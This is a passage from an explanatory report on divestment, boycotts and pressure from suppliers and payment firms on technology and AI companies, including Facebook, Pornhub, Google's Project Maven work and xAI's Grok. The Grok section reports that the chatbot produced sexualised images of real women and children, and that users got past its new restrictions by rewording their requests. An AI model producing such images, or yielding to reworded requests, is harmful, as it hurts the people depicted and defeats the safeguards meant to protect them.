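Berk and van Binsbergen also checked the prediction against share prices from 2002 to 2021. When a company entered FTSE's responsible index, its price rose by an average of 0.24%, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

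The estimate assumes that other investors are free to buy what divesting investors sell, and that clean and dirty shares are close substitutes. Both assumptions are reasonable for big listed companies but much less so for a small coal company that borrows from three banks, which is one reason the result does not contradict Green and Vallee's.

### Could expensive capital make a company worse?

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, find that heavy polluters' environmental impact got considerably worse when their financing costs rose, and that the impact of companies that were already clean barely changed when their costs fell. The result for heavy polluters contradicts the assumption behind divestment campaigns that a polluter will pollute less if its capital becomes more expensive.

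A likely reason is that cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off slowly, so a company short of funds delays building a new plant and runs the old one harder. Clean companies have few emissions left to cut. In a hypothetical example, an insurer that emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year saves 500 tonnes by halving its emissions, while a cement maker that emits 5 million tonnes saves 50,000 by cutting 1%. Many investors reward percentage cuts, so they would favor the insurer.

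Hartzmark and Shue studied changes in financing costs in general, not only those caused by divestment. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right that divestment hardly changes these costs, it can't do much harm by raising them. Hartzmark and Shue's finding matters more for campaigns strong enough to make it much harder for a company to raise money. Even then, the pressure could reduce pollution if it forced the company to close plants, as happened with coal.

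Alex Edmans, Doron Levit and Jan Schneemeier have argued that investors should hold shares in a polluting company if it is cleaning up and refuse them if it is not, because a company has no reason to change if investors will shun it whatever it does.

### Selling or voting

Investors who sell their shares also give up their votes. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that the buyers will probably care less about the company's conduct than the sellers did, so shareholders as a group become less likely to press for change. They suggest that investors who want influence should buy more shares and vote them.

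Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared the two approaches mathematically in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). Suppose a precaution would cost a company $100 million and spare other people $300 million of harm. An investor who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100, but society as a whole would be $200 million better off. If her vote decided the matter, she would vote yes even if she cared only slightly about strangers. Voice therefore leads to the right result whenever most shareholders are at least a little public-spirited.

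In the model, exit (selling shares) produces the best outcome only if nearly everyone cares a lot, which is a much stronger condition than voice (voting them) requires. This is because when a concerned shareholder sells, someone less scrupulous buys, which undoes most of the effect. Exit still does better than voice when most shareholders are purely selfish, because the concerned minority would lose every vote.

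The argument assumes that ownership is widely spread, that shareholders vote on the decision itself, and that the company does what the majority wants. In practice, shareholder votes are usually advisory, and most people own shares through funds that vote for them. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior* (2023) adds that pressing a company to change probably costs a fund more than choosing shares by their published scores, so even responsible funds may lack the staff or the incentive to press companies.

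The founders of Anthropic and Meta can outvote everyone else, so the argument for keeping shares to influence the company largely fails there, and a concerned investor who sells gives up very little influence. Keeping the shares makes more sense at Microsoft and Amazon, where no one has a controlling vote.

### Divestment from AI companies

There is little sign so far of an organised campaign to persuade investors to sell shares in frontier AI companies over the dangers of their models. The public officials who objected to Anthropic's share sale wanted it delayed, and the Center for AI Safety did not ask investors to stay away in its statement.

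The nearest examples concern military and government work, not how companies test their models. In October 2024 the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold about $24 million of shares in Palantir, the military software company, because it feared that Palantir's work for Israel would involve Storebrand in breaches of humanitarian law. The stake was roughly 0.02% of Palantir, whose share price more than tripled over the following year. In the spring of 2024, student protesters at Columbia University asked the university to divest from companies with ties to Israel, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and it refused.

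A larger campaign over safety would also have little effect on the companies' cost of capital. As an example with invented figures, say investors with 5% of all wealth refused to hold shares in any frontier AI company, these companies made up 30% of the market, and their shares had a correlation of 0.8 with other shares. Under Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, the required return would rise by 3.4 basis points. On $60 billion of new shares, that is about $20 million a year, roughly what Anthropic earned every three hours in the third quarter of 2026.

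The formula describes public markets, where millions of people can buy what others refuse. A private funding round is different because few investors can put in $10 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied most of OpenAI's $122 billion round in early 2026. If those three had refused, OpenAI might not have been able to replace their money at a price it would accept, whereas a refusal by a dozen universities would have made no difference.

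How much a refusal hurts also depends on how soon the company needs new money. OpenAI still spends far more than it earns, so it is more exposed than Anthropic, which has about $264 billion available. Google and Meta can pay for AI from advertising profits. If such a company is buying back its own shares, a lower share price even saves it money.

No frontier AI company has most of its debt due within a year, as South Africa did in 1985. The smaller firms that borrow to build data centres for these companies come closest, but most of their loans are long-term.

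If a campaign did make money scarce, Hartzmark and Shue's finding would be a reason for worry. Safety testing costs money and delays sales, so a company under financial pressure might cut it first. But training a more capable model costs far more than testing one, so a shortage of capital could also delay the next model. Evidence about factory emissions can't show which effect would be larger.

Investors who care about safety could also pay for work that would not otherwise happen. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little, because somebody else will fund it, whereas an investor who accepts a loss can make possible a project that no ordinary investor would fund. In AI, that might be independent testing, or research on how to control models, with results that anyone may use. Investors who had made money on AI shares could fund such work with some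 of their gains.

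## Earlier campaigns against Facebook, Pornhub and Google

Advertisers, payment firms and employees can also withdraw something a company needs, and all three did so to large technology companies between 2018 and 2020. More than a thousand advertisers withdrew their spending from Facebook but won few concessions. Pornhub took down most of its videos four days after two card networks stopped processing its payments.

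| | Facebook, July 2020 | Pornhub, December 2020 | Google, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who acted | over 1,000 advertisers | Visa and Mastercard | thousands of employees |
| Demand | do more against hate speech | keep illegal videos off the site | leave Project Maven |
| Money at stake | about 1% of a quarter's revenue | all Visa and Mastercard sales on the site | a contract reported at about $9 million |
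| Response | new bans on some hateful posts | removed about 10 million videos | let the contract lapse, pledged not to build weapons |
| Afterwards | loosened other rules in 2025 | cards still suspended in August 2022 | dropped the pledge in February 2025 |

### The advertisers' boycott of Facebook

The Stop Hate for Profit campaign asked companies not to buy advertising on Facebook during July 2020. Its organisers, including the Anti-Defamation League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, wanted Facebook to do more to stop hate from spreading. They had already tried talking to the company, according to Fortune (2020). Verizon, Unilever and Honda were among the first large companies to join.

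Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers. Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020) reports that its finance chief, David Wehner, told investors the 100 largest supplied about 16% of revenue in the second quarter. Search Engine Land's *Did the Facebook Ads boycott actually work?* puts their share at 6%, based on an analysis by the research firm Pathmatics. Wehner's figure is probably more accurate, since he could see the accounts.

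Facebook's revenue in the third quarter, which included the boycott, was $21.5 billion, 22% more than a year earlier. If the top 100 advertisers supplied 16% of that, they paid about $1.15 billion a month. If all of them had stopped advertising for all of July, Facebook's revenue for the quarter would still have grown by about 15%.

Most of Facebook's largest advertisers kept buying ads during the boycott. The 100 companies that had spent the most in the first half of 2020 spent 12% less in July than a year earlier, according to *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?* (Hsu and Lutz, 2020). Twelve per cent of $1.15 billion is about $140 million. An analyst quoted by Fortune called the loss a "blip" and expected it to be somewhat larger, at $200 million, or about 1% of the quarter's revenue.

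Facebook sells advertising by auction, so when a big company stops bidding, another advertiser gets the space, perhaps at a slightly lower price. Many small firms were looking for customers during the pandemic and felt they had to keep advertising there. The boycott also had an end date, although some advertisers, such as Ben & Jerry's, stayed away longer. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told employees in July that advertisers would be back "soon enough".

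Facebook did change some of its rules over the following months, banning posts that deny or distort the Holocaust, photographs of people in blackface, and posts that promote stereotypes about Jews. According to Fortune, Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, denied that advertisers were the reason and pointed to an audit of the company's record on civil rights. Facebook would probably have denied it even if it had given in to advertisers, but the sums involved support her account. The press coverage of the boycott may have mattered more than the lost advertising revenue, and Hsu and Lutz thought the boycott might have hurt Facebook's reputation more than its profits.

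The new bans were narrow and did not commit Facebook to stricter rules overall. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, loosened its wider rules on hateful speech, though it kept the bans on Holocaust denial and blackface.

### Visa, Mastercard and Pornhub

In early December 2020 the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof accused Pornhub of hosting videos of rape and of children. Visa and Mastercard said they would investigate. Pornhub then banned downloads and uploads by unverified users, and promised more moderation. Two days later, on 10 December, both networks blocked their cards on the site (Fortune's *Visa, Mastercard won’t allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020)).

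On 14 December Pornhub suspended every video that had not come from a verified partner or performer. The number of videos on the site fell from 13.5 million on Sunday night to 2.9 million by Monday afternoon, according to BuzzFeed News.

The order of events helps to separate the causes. Press coverage and the threat of an investigation were enough to make Pornhub adopt new rules for future uploads. It removed the old videos only after it lost card payments, while the bad press and the risk of lawsuits stayed the same.

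Visa and Mastercard are in a much stronger position with Pornhub than an advertiser is because they process its customers' payments, even though they buy nothing from it themselves. A subscriber whose Visa card stops working can try a Mastercard, unless both networks refuse. Pornhub could not solve that problem by finding new customers, because they would have the same cards.

A card network also loses very little money by leaving. Suppose a site sells $100 million of subscriptions a year by card, and the network keeps 0.2% (both figures are invented). Cutting off the site would cost the network $200,000 a year and the site up to $100 million. Under the first section's rule for threats, the network's threat to leave is easy to believe, and the lost money is hard for the site to replace. An advertiser, by contrast, gives up a useful way of finding customers by boycotting a site.

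Advertisers, however, could still pay by card through TrafficJunky, the advertising arm of Pornhub's owner, MindGeek. Mastercard (2022) closed this route in August 2022, saying that a court ruling had made it aware of the advertising revenue. Visa did the same because of a legal decision it disagreed with, which suggests that the networks were partly protecting themselves. In *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity* (2022), Visa also confirmed that its cards still did not work on Pornhub, twenty months after the site had removed most of its videos. A company has less reason to comply after a cut-off than before one if complying will not restore its payments.

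### Objections to the card networks' power

Pornhub complained that the networks had singled it out "because we are an adult content platform", not because its policies were worse than its peers', according to Digital TV Europe's *Pornhub purges millions of videos in major shift for adult industry* (2020). The complaint was self-serving, but the networks had cut off a legal business before any court had ruled on the accusations. Nobody elects Visa's managers, and a company that loses both networks has no comparable firm to turn to.

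In 2021 Mastercard introduced standards that require every site selling adult content to have checks on the age and consent of everybody shown, and controls to block and remove unlawful material. Both are reasonable protections for people whose abusers film them. But the American Civil Liberties Union and a coalition that included groups led by sex workers asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. They argued in the ACLU's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) that the policy seriously harms sex workers, that they cannot avoid it, and that it has no demonstrable benefit.

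Payment firms often go further than the law requires, because a lawful adult business brings them little revenue and some risk. Lawful performers can therefore lose their income under rules aimed at other people's crimes. In a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses said the payment firm Stripe had banned them. The association's Mike Stabile gave this figure in 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* and thought it was too low because many sex workers never try to use Stripe.

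Governments can also use payment firms to restrict things they could not easily ban themselves. In August 2025, 47 state and territorial attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to stop serving sellers of deepfake pornography (fake sexual images of real people). They cited Pornhub as a precedent (State Attorneys General, 2025). The request was not an order, and few people would defend these sellers. But a payment firm will find it hard to refuse 47 attorneys general, and the next request might concern constitutionally protected speech.

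### Google's employees and Project Maven

In 2018 thousands of Google's employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published AI principles that listed four "Applications we will not pursue", including weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

Press reports put the contract at about $9 million, roughly what Google's parent, Alphabet, took in every 35 minutes that year, though the work might have grown much larger. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles.

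Google's employees had leverage that its customers lacked. They knew about Maven, which Google had not publicized, and could tell journalists about it or refuse to work on it. They could also resign, and they were scarce and in demand among Google's competitors. A leading AI researcher who leaves may take years of experience to another company, a greater loss to Google than the few dollars of advertising a year it loses when someone stops using its search engine in protest. As at OpenAI in 2023, the employees' threat was serious because the company also needed them for its other work.

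Google removed all four commitments on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making them (Tiku and De Vynck (2025), *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). In response to questions, Google pointed to a blog post that argued "democracies should lead in AI development" (Love, Solon and Alba (2025), *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

Google had published the pledge on its own website, so it needed nobody's permission to change it. Its employees had also lost some of their leverage. Technology companies had cut many jobs since 2022, and in 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after protests against a cloud contract with Israel's government. *Google Revises AI Principles, Lifting Ban on Weapons and Surveillance Applications* notes that the pledge had once set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were also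 taking military work, so an engineer who objected had fewer AI companies to move to.

### Research on boycotts

Brayden King of Northwestern University has done much of the research on why boycotts succeed. His *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) studied boycotts of large listed companies that five American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 (37%) conceded something, according to a university summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were most likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of press coverage, and coverage had a stronger effect if the company's reputation had recently declined.

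*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) estimates more cautiously, from several studies, that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win a concession. Both rates leave out boycotts that no national newspaper mentioned. Those presumably succeed less often, so the rate for all boycotts is probably lower.

The 2011 study covers 133 boycotts with 189 targets. King ran an event study, as Teoh and colleagues did for South Africa, looking at each company's share price when the boycott began and on each day of further coverage. The price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national newspaper coverage, according to the Kellogg School of Management (2011). For a company worth $100 billion, that is a loss of almost $1 billion in market value per day of coverage.

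Demonstrations and celebrity support brought a boycott more coverage but did not affect the initial fall in the target's share price. Boycotts of large companies got more coverage and caused larger initial falls. Companies with spare cash or little debt lost less of their share value, and Facebook and Google fit that description well.

Lost sales usually matter much less. King said in Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that "the typical boycott doesn’t have much impact on sales revenue", partly because people keep buying out of habit and partly because many boycotters were never customers. QuitGPT fits this pattern, with a lot of publicity but few confirmed cancellations.

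Public support, rather than press coverage, may explain why companies concede, since newspapers may give more space to causes that are already popular. The data also end in 2005, before most people used social media. By 2017 King had seen so many boycotts that he wondered whether companies would do better to "wait it out".

Companies can also respond to a boycott by improving their image, without conceding anything or admitting that the critics have a point. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied 221 boycotts and found that the targets then publicised more of their good works, such as gifts to charity, especially when press coverage was heavy. An AI company could similarly respond to a protest over a dangerous model by announcing a grant for education.

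Newer studies have measured purchases directly. In July 2020 the chief executive of the food company Goya praised President Trump. Trump's opponents organized a boycott, and his supporters campaigned for people to buy more. SciTechDaily reports that Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that neither campaign had a lasting effect on sales. The new buyers, mostly in strongly Republican areas, soon stopped buying. Sales in heavily Democratic counties were slightly lower for up to eight weeks, but Latinos, Goya's most valuable customers, did not buy less.

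A larger study of how shoppers react to bad news about companies' social and environmental conduct had similar results. It found that such issues divide consumers, so the customers a company loses and those it gains often cancel out (University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*). An AI company that took a controversial military contract might also lose some users and attract others.

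### Which firms could cut off an AI company?

Cloud suppliers could do an AI company the most harm, but they would also lose a lot themselves, as they would with Anthropic. App stores and card networks would lose much less. They can interfere with sales to individuals but have little power over the contracts that supply most of Anthropic's revenue.

In most countries Apple decides which apps people can install on an iPhone. If it removed ChatGPT, owners could still use it and subscribe through a web browser. Visa and Mastercard could do more damage, because people who subscribe on the website also usually pay by card. OpenAI probably brings in between $5 billion and $12 billion a year from consumer subscriptions, and would lose much of that if both networks refused to carry the payments. Neither network is known to have threatened this.

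Apple threatened xAI in January 2026, after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real women and some children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made over eleven days and found 101 sexualised images of children. From this it estimated that Grok had made 23,000 such images in that period.

Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and Musk's social network X, where people were sharing the images. They wrote that inaction would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that getting apps from their stores is safer than installing them directly (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). The argument was shrewd because Apple relies on the same claim to defend its control over what people install.

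The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* summarises Apple's letter to the senators describing its response. Apple found that both X and Grok broke its rules and asked for a plan to fix the violations. It rejected the first update because the "changes didn’t go far enough". In the next round, it accepted X but rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove Grok. It later approved a version of Grok that it considered substantially improved.

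During these weeks xAI limited the editing of images of real people, blocked image generation in some countries and restricted image editing to paying subscribers. Lawmakers and advocacy groups were also pressing xAI, so Apple was not solely responsible for these changes. But Apple had made a specific demand and could test each new version before approving it, so xAI would have found it much harder to satisfy Apple with a promise. Even so, NBC News found that users could get around some of the restrictions by rewording their requests.

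Apple's leverage has limits. Its reviewers examine what an app shows its users, and have no obvious way to find out whether the app's underlying model could help somebody attack a power station. Apple also earns commissions from the apps it polices. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites an estimate by the Tech Transparency Project that the two companies together made $3.9 billion from apps that can create fake nude images. Sherman counts Grok among these apps, so the estimate may include a lot of spending unrelated to such images.

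Apple has been more willing to remove small apps. In July 2026, after legal action, it took down several that undress people in photographs, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026). In October it added an explicit ban on such apps to its rules. Grok was still in both stores in December, when Sherman, a campaigner for the feminist group UltraViolet, called for attorneys general to act against the stores.

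The card networks have been similarly inconsistent with AI companies. The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it* contrasts their long record of strictness about child sexual abuse material with their response to Grok. After xAI limited image editing to subscribers, payment firms were processing payments for the feature that had caused the scandal.

Civitai, a much smaller site for sharing AI models that generate images, lost its card payments in May 2025 (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). The same month it banned models made to imitate real people, citing pressure from payment firms and new laws. Its users had already begun copying the models, and they later uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A payment firm can make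 a site stop distributing a model, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.
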